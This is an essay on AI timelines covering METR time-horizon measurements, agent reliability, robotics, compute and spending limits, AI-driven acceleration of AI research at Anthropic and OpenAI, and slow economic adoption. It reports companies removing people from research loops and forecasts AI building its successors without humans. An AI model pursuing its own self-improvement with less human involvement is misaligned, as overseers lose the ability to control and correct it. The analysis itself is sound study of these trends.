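The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), extended the trend and projected that AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, AI will reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2027.

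The measurements became unreliable when the results were most striking. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails, and by January 2026 it had few left (METR, 2026). Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates more. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). From May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't give a reliable figure above 16 hours, so its chart could show that Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours but not by how much.

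*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks in November, which raised the limit on the task lengths that could be measured. Timing people on work that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and METR estimated how long humans would need for the new tasks. The figure for Astra is therefore better evidence that the trend has continued than of exactly how far it has gone.

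Making tasks harder doesn't make them realistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on contrived software tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. A computer can score every task, an agent rarely has to deal with anyone else, and a single mistake seldom ruins the work. METR admits most of this. It says its tasks show what a newcomer could do without background knowledge, and that agents do worse as tasks get messier.

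METR's November update also included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best when a computer can check the answer. It takes longer to check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

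### The same kind of AI on real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents complete work from their own researchers. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these figures to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's tests were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

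Naam's figure for OpenAI fits what the company published. In September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, it gave these success rates for tasks that agents did on their own:

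| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the October column, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March column gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. At the pace of those seven months, the 50% horizon would double every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. This check is rough because it uses two bands of long tasks to estimate success on short ones, but it supports Naam's claim that the gap between tests and dependable real work is growing.

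METR's measurements could still be right despite the gap. An expert who knows a project can finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers, who are new to it, so the two sets of hours aren't equivalent. A tenfold difference would leave only about a threefold gap at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, also relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If people delegate harder tasks to better agents, the success rate understates the progress. Google's figure, which Naam took from a chart published with Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

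Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. An average of these rates is a poor guide to when AI could do a whole job, since the job also includes the tasks AI does worst.

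### How often is often enough?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that readers can learn nothing about reliable performance from a graph of 50% success. The threshold does matter. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

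AI agents may struggle with long tasks because small errors accumulate. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has used this argument against language models for years. The argument can be tested. If it is right, an agent that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks should succeed at only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of ten-hour tasks.

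In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), experienced workers rated AI's answers to about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from across the American economy. When tasks were ten times longer, AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower, at around 53% instead of 60%. It would have fallen much further if AI had a constant chance of making a mistake at each step. METR's data also fit poorly with that assumption. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so much of its unreliability came from particular tasks it couldn't do rather than from random mistakes.

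Even so, Mertens and colleagues' results show how AI could take decades to become reliable. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The best models failed about 30% of tasks in late 2025. If that rate halves every 2.5 years, it would fall to 1% in about 2038 and 0.1% in about 2046. They also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This much faster growth is consistent with the slow fall in failures because success rates drop only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement across all tasks lets AI do much longer tasks at the success rate it used to have on short ones.

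Many jobs don't need a 0.1% failure rate. The raters counted an answer as a failure if a manager would have wanted any edits, and human colleagues' work often needs edits too. But the study covered only tasks that GPT-4 had classified as suitable for AI help, so the failure rate across all office work is probably higher. Unreliability could hold AI back for 20 years, but mainly in work where errors are dangerous and hard to catch.

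### Physical skill

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels easier to us than algebra because the brain does the difficult part of walking without our noticing, and because we are bad at algebra.

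AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but there is still no robot that can do all the work of a hotel cleaner. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data. Many train robots on video of people working, but video doesn't record touch, which a human hand senses with about 17,000 receptors.

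Robots also have nothing like the internet to learn from. A person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 750 million hours to read 15 trillion tokens. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose AI for robots, trained its first model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot movement. That is a 75,000-fold difference, which is large even though an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of robot movement.

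That shortage could end quickly once robots become useful enough to sell. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 730 million hours a year. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, although they made many mistakes. Making robots reliable enough for customers to pay for a fleet is difficult, since a robot that breaks one plate in 50 is not much use in a kitchen. As with driverless cars, rare failures could mean that robots still need human supervisors many years after the first good demonstration.

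The difficulty of giving AI physical skills is the most plausible cause of a delay of several decades, but it would hold back only the milestones that include physical work, not the automation of remote work.

### Are language models the wrong architecture?

LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He argues that text leaves out most of what children learn by watching and handling objects, and that producing words one after another is a poor substitute for planning. He proposes instead a world model, which learns from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. It would predict only the features that matter, such as where a thrown ball will land, and ignore unpredictable details,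 such as how each leaf behind it moves.

Language models' results in mathematics and programming are hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't plan. A proof thousands of lines long needs a plan, whatever happens inside the system that writes it. LeCun's argument about the physical world fits the evidence much better, since progress in robotics has been slow.

The best current systems also do much more than imitate text. Companies have them learn by trial and error, connect them to programs that run code or check proofs, and increasingly train them on images and sound. Marcus credits a good part of the recent progress to these programs and thinks it vindicates his long-standing view that neural networks need help from explicit rules. Even if he and LeCun are right that predicting text is not enough by itself, AGI may be no further away, because companies have already begun adding other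 training methods, tools and data.

If AGI does need an architecture nobody has invented, the delay would be the time needed to invent it plus the time needed to develop it. Development may be quick. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. A new design would start with far better chips and many more engineers than the transformer did. Inventing it could take anything from a year to many decades, and McCarthy's old range of five to 500 years is hard to improve on. The best evidence against a very long wait is that there are few clear examples left of purely mental tasks on which AI makes no progress.

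### Data, chips, electricity and money

Much of AI's recent progress came from using more computing power, and each input to AI, including training text, has limits. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that AI companies would use up all of it between 2026 and 2032. Companies can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times, adding video, or having models generate new material. Generated material works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard the wrong answers, so a shortage of human data would be most serious in subjects that depend on judgment.

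Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined the physical limits on scaling. Its central estimate was that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Electricity would probably be the tightest constraint, and the paper expected single sites to draw one to five gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. In September 2026, Epoch put the largest operating AI data centre at about 0.95 gigawatts.

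AI companies may run out of money before they run out of electricity. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. Four more years of 77% growth would bring the total to $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual US GDP. Spending would level off unless revenue grew enough to justify it, and that growth would have to be enormous.

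A simple calculation shows what a slowdown would mean. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a thousandfold increase takes

*n* = ln(1000) / ln(*g*)

years. The computing power used to train the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, which gives 4.3 years. If spending stopped growing, the remaining increase would come from better chips, which have given about 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year. The same thousandfold increase would then take 20.5 years.

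Better algorithms would make up for much of this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Thousandfold gain from compute alone | With algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
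| 1.4-fold | 20.5 years | 5.0 years |

On these figures, progress would be half as fast if spending stopped growing. But researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, and some improvements help only in very large models, so algorithmic progress could slow too. If it slowed to half its usual rate on a logarithmic scale, or 1.7-fold a year, the thousandfold gain would take about eight years. AI could counteract this slowdown by speeding up research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's very rough estimate that Anthropic's pace has already doubled, mostly because of AI, although Anthropic redacted the key evidence.

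Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow before 2030, and in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Recent gains have depended heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models work for longer on each question. Both started as a small part of companies' computing budgets, so companies could expand them many times over in a couple of years. Once they account for a large share, they can grow only as fast as the whole budget. There was no sign of a slowdown by the autumn of 2026, though Ord's forecast was for 2027 or later. OpenAI's internal index of capabilities had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measured from late 2024 with a different mix of tests.

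### Which of these could last for decades?

Limits on computing power would most likely delay AI by years. They could stretch the wait to two decades only if spending and algorithms both stalled, and each would have to stay stalled for a long time. Weak memory and poor judgment could also turn out to be problems of a few years, because companies have only recently begun to work on them seriously. Dexterity, extreme reliability and some ability that nobody has yet identified are better candidates for a delay of many decades. Certain results over the next few years would help to tell these possibilities apart:

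| Obstacle | Would suggest a delay of years | Would suggest a delay of decades |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | An AI gets better at one job for months without anyone rewriting its instructions | Each new model still needs the same corrections every week |
| Judgment | Experts start to use research ideas and tests that AI designed | Several generations of larger models produce nothing they want |
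| Physical skill | Robots make steadily fewer mistakes in unfamiliar homes as their training data grows | More data helps only in places that resemble the training data |
| Computing power | Training keeps getting cheaper after spending levels off | Algorithms stop improving when spending does |

OpenAI's records of its own work could show fairly soon whether unreliability will hold AI back for long. If the 80% horizon on that work is 16 minutes and doubles every four months, as the horizon on METR's tests has done, it will reach 17 hours by October 2028 and 40 hours a few months later. If it doubles every 19 months, it will be only about 38 minutes in October 2028 and won't reach 40 hours until 2038.

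## Would AI that does AI research remove the obstacles?

The most serious challenge to long timelines is that machines might do the research needed to remove the obstacles. Estimates of how long an obstacle will last usually assume that people do this research, but a problem that would take people 40 years might take machines only a few. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

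### How research effort becomes progress

Economists often model research with this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*¹⁻ᵇ × *L*ᶜ

*A* is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, and *L* is research effort. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *L*ᶜ / *A*ᵇ

The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If *b* is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the technology is twice as good. The exponent *c* measures the returns to more effort, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If *c* is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate.

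Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for evidence of *b* in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The density of transistors on computer chips grew about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but research effort had to grow about 6.8% a year to sustain that pace. By 2014, doubling the density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

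Growth stays steady only if *L*ᶜ and *A*ᵇ rise at the same rate, so *b*/*c* equals the growth of effort divided by the growth of the technology. That ratio is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, for chips, and Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 3 for the whole American economy. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the extra effort improved chips more than a millionfold, while the economy's productivity rose only a few times over. As long as people do the research, steady progress requires ever more researchers, so a falling population could eventually slow it.

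### When software supplies the effort

Now suppose AI models do the research and *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* makes the growth rate proportional to

*A*ᶜ⁻ᵇ

If *c* is larger than *b*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. If *c* is smaller, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, although it never stops.

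Each doubling of efficiency takes 2ᵇ⁻ᶜ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that automation at first cuts the doubling time from its recent eight months to four, and that the number of chips doesn't change.

| *c* − *b* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 13 months |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 30 months |
| 0 | The same | 40 months |
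| −0.2 | 15% longer | 81 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled such an acceleration for Forethought in 2025. Their central estimate was that *c* is 1.2 times *b* for AI software, but they thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 times was plausible. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

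Whether *c* exceeds *b* matters less for long timelines than for an explosion. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing, but a thousandfold gain still takes less than seven years. Doubling every eight months would take about as long, and human researchers could maintain that pace only if their number kept growing.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the argument to technology in general. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of work AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year there are 2.5 times as many chips to run it and each chip can do ten times as much work as the year before. They think that if this growth continued after AI contributed as much as all human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in under a decade.

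Human effort growing at 4% a year would rise 50-fold over a century. Fitting that century's progress into ten years would require a growth rate ten times higher at every level of technology. According to the equation for *g*, if *c* = 1, this takes ten times the effort at each level, or 500 times today's human effort by the end of the decade. If *c* = 0.5, it takes 100 times the effort at each level, or 5,000 times today's human effort by the end. AI effort growing 25-fold a year would pass both figures within three years of matching human effort. The fact that ideas get harder to find is therefore not enough on its own to justify long timelines, even with a *b* as high as the one for the whole economy. However, the calculation assumes that research requires only thought, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields such as particle physics and drug development, where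 experiments are expensive or slow.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI research also needs experiments, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre could spend most of their time waiting for results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI for the estimate that progress would probably be slower than it is today if "all the most brilliant people in the world" worked at one AI company with a hundredth of its current computing power.

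One way to include this in the model is to split research effort into thinking, *T*, and the computing power available for experiments, *K*:

*L* = *T*ˢ × *K*¹⁻ˢ

Here *s* is the weight of thinking. If *K* is fixed and *T* rises with *A*, then *L* rises as *A*ˢ, and growth accelerates only if *s* × *c* exceeds *b*. If *c* is 1.2 times *b* and thinking and experiments have equal weight, *s* × *c* is 0.6 times *b*, so growth doesn't accelerate.

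Even this formula may be too generous, because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If every discovery needs a minimum number of large experiments, progress has a limit that only more chips can raise. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Unlimited thinking could overcome a fixed supply of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

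Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this number in 2025. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers became more expensive relative to computing power over that period, so Whitfill and Wu could see how far the companies had substituted one for the other. Using total computing power, they got an elasticity of about 2.6, which would allow a software-driven acceleration. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models, the elasticity was near zero. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and data from four companies can't show that.

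People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers choose better experiments. They can drop bad ideas before testing them, find bugs before a long training run starts and stop a failing run early. If only one large experiment in ten now teaches its designers anything useful, choosing perfectly would help as much as having ten times the computing power. This gain can happen only once, since the success rate can't go above 100%. It also depends on research judgment, which is among current AI's weaker skills. More efficient algorithms also help by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, unless companies respond by making their models bigger.

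Mathematics needs no experiments, so AI can do a lot of it quickly by running many agents at once. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. No company could fit a century of large training runs into 88 hours, however many agents it had.

### How much AI research do machines do already?

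AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research they have automated. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, collected many of these figures in November 2026. Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from AL0, where people use no AI, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous.

| Company and measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
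| Anthropic, code | Over 90% in November 2026 | Code added to the company's systems that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, "AI collaborates" or higher (AL3 to AL5) | Over 90% | Work where AI does at least large parts under close human direction |
| Anthropic, "AI leads" (AL4) | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Work where AI does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve |
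| Anthropic, fully autonomous (AL5) | None | Work where AI needs no people |
| OpenAI, agent effort | 5.7 workdays per human workday in November 2026 | The amount of work agents do, whether or not it is useful |

These figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had done. Companies disclose what they choose, and each defines its measures differently, so the table can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has automated more. Pistillo and colleagues warn that counts of code and agent workdays may reflect quantity more than quality. OpenAI's agent workdays include many failures, since its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted on their own.

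People still set the research priorities and approve the largest training runs at both companies, and their involvement could become the main limit on the pace of progress. Anthropic found that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without those waits, the same sessions could do up to five times as much work, so a company that removes its staff from one step gains more from removing them from the next. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to keep removing them. The companies' forecasts for AI that builds its successors without people fall in 2027 and 2028, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

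Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how extra code affects the speed of research. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time coding, and each project still needs the same amount of her other work. Even instant coding would then at most double the code she produces. If a company's code output per engineer rises far more than that, either the other work was not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code has little value, perhaps because staff now test ideas they would once have dismissed. Others at METR disagree with his model.

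### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

The speed of progress is a better measure than the amount of code, and Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold based on it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's productivity doesn't by itself meet the threshold, because a shortage of computing power could still limit progress.

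Anthropic's statements changed quickly in 2026. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also called a figure above two plausible. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. It did not say which models or how much acceleration it expected. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that the model had probably not met the threshold.

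The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and the staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

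Their main evidence was a combined index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that other changes, such as new data or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted so long.

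There are several reasons to be cautious about the estimate. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. OpenAI's internal index shows nothing like a doubling, though it uses different tests. Anthropic also supplied the data METR used, and before publication it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying that the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).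 He also said that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much less reliable. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and wording.

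Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

With *s* = 12, the result is 2 when *f* is about 55%. If that share stayed the same, infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speed only to 2.2. The future pace would then depend mostly on whether AI could take over the other 45%, some of which is waiting for experiments. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

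A doubled pace does not show that *c* exceeds *b*, because adding many AI workers speeds up research at first even if the acceleration later fades. A better test is whether each new generation of models increases the speed again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress, measured on one company's models, is too little evidence to show that the acceleration will compound.

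### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagreed about this before most of the evidence existed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to go from helping with code to doing research by itself, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Yet technical doubts about an intelligence explosion came up in 16 interviews. Computing power was mentioned as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

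The researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers had seen unreleased models and had watched earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

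In 15 interviews, researchers separated having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that a few exceptional ideas produce most of the progress, while models learn what is typical. Two others thought generating ideas was easy and the problem was recognising the good ones. The events of 2026 mostly fit the distinction between having ideas and carrying them out. AI's time horizon on METR's tests reached about 40 hours, a milestone one company researcher had named, but METR's staff still had no use for the tests that models designed.

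The interviews can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through contacts and recommendations. The comparison between companies and universities included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, and Claude sorted their positions. The academics might also answer differently after the past year's results in mathematics.

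### Which arguments for long timelines survive?

If the feedback loop works, it undermines any argument based on how many years of human research remain. Suppose a missing ability would take today's researchers 40 years to discover. At twice the pace it would take 20, which is just long enough to count as a long timeline. If the pace starts at double and doubles again every year, it would take about four. Hanson's method of dividing the remaining distance by past speed would fail for the same reason, even if he measured both correctly.

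Arguments about the physical world are much stronger. AI can design a better robot hand in simulation, but somebody still has to build the hand and test it on real objects. Factories and power stations also take time to build. Better software can reduce the building and testing needed, since a good designer needs fewer prototypes, but it can't eliminate them. This limit is even stronger in biology, where an experiment on ageing may have to wait for the subjects to age. Fast AI research also does little by itself to make hospitals, courts or building firms use the results.

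Weak research judgment could prevent AI from speeding up its own development, because doing ten times as much work on unpromising ideas may achieve little. This would support a long timeline only if AI's judgment failed to improve alongside its other abilities for a couple of decades, which is possible but now looks unlikely.

Companies or governments could also slow the process deliberately. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might soon be able to. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile article that quotes his announcement, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also bars each new leading model from working on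 future models for 14 days, apart from safety research. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Ten generations of models with a 90-day wait each would add about two and a half years. A delay of decades would require much longer waits, enforced by every country with a leading AI company.

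## How long after capable AI is built would the economy change?

If a company built an AI tomorrow that could do most office work, the economy would not change immediately. Other firms would have to buy it, work out what they could trust it to do, and reorganise around it. Many economists and computer scientists think this will take decades, however fast the research goes. Others expect AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, partly because it could do some of the reorganising itself.

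### Why electric factories took forty years

Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but electricity did not reach more than half of American homes and factories until 1925, according to *What Will the "Electrification" of AI Look Like?*. In a 1990 article, the Stanford economic historian Paul David explained why factories gained so little from electricity at first.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts to each machine, and owners stacked the machines on several dark floors to keep them close to the engine. Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika*, a Turkish retelling of David's article, describes how most owners, when electricity came, put one big motor where the engine had stood and kept everything else. This brought almost no measurable gain in productivity, according to *new technologies take time to reach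 the productivity stats*.

The gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them. Productivity rose in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first motors arrived.

Slow learning caused only part of the delay. Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered mill that still worked, so many waited until they needed a new building. Electricity was also expensive in the early years. Office work has fewer such obstacles because a firm can change its software without replacing its building, but the firm still has to redesign jobs, as the factories did.

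Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to EY's *tech disruptions can inform the economic impact of ai*, American labour productivity grew by more than 2% a year from 1998 to 2005, roughly two decades after personal computers went on sale. The delay was about half as long as for electricity, though two cases are too few to show that delays are getting shorter.

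### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large but gradual effects. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and people adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

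In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) added a slower fourth stage in which whole industries reorganise. He said this stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI unusually early. For example, if AI could write large programs without serious bugs, it might make more sense for each team to have its own software than for billions of people to share one product. Many software companies might then be unnecessary, but their customers would need years to learn to do without them.

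He also argued that coding was never the main constraint on software. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result make up about two-thirds of the work, and AI has not reduced either, so even instant coding would let a team produce only 1.5 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their June 2026 essay "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

Unreliability is another reason for the delay. Narayanan's team found that AI agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. In the first case a firm can hand those tasks over to the agent, but in the second it has to check all of the agent's work. METR's results for GPT-5 showed some of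 both patterns.

Narayanan's examples from the labour market are less persuasive. He pointed out that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would disappear, and that translators' employment has stayed roughly level even though machine translation was close to human quality years ago. These cases show that jobs can survive when AI takes over one of their tasks, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all of those tasks.

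His timeline is also shorter than the word "normal" suggests. He thinks today's models are already capable enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, even if they never improve. Counting from 2026, that means about 2046, which is barely a long timeline. He makes an exception for a sharp break, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, but doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will replace people in much of their work within a few decades.

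The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a longer estimate in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), writing that the AI revolution is less than five years old and could take a century. He argues that AI has given most people few tangible new goods and that society resists change more than it did in earlier periods. A century from ChatGPT's release would end in 2122.

### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

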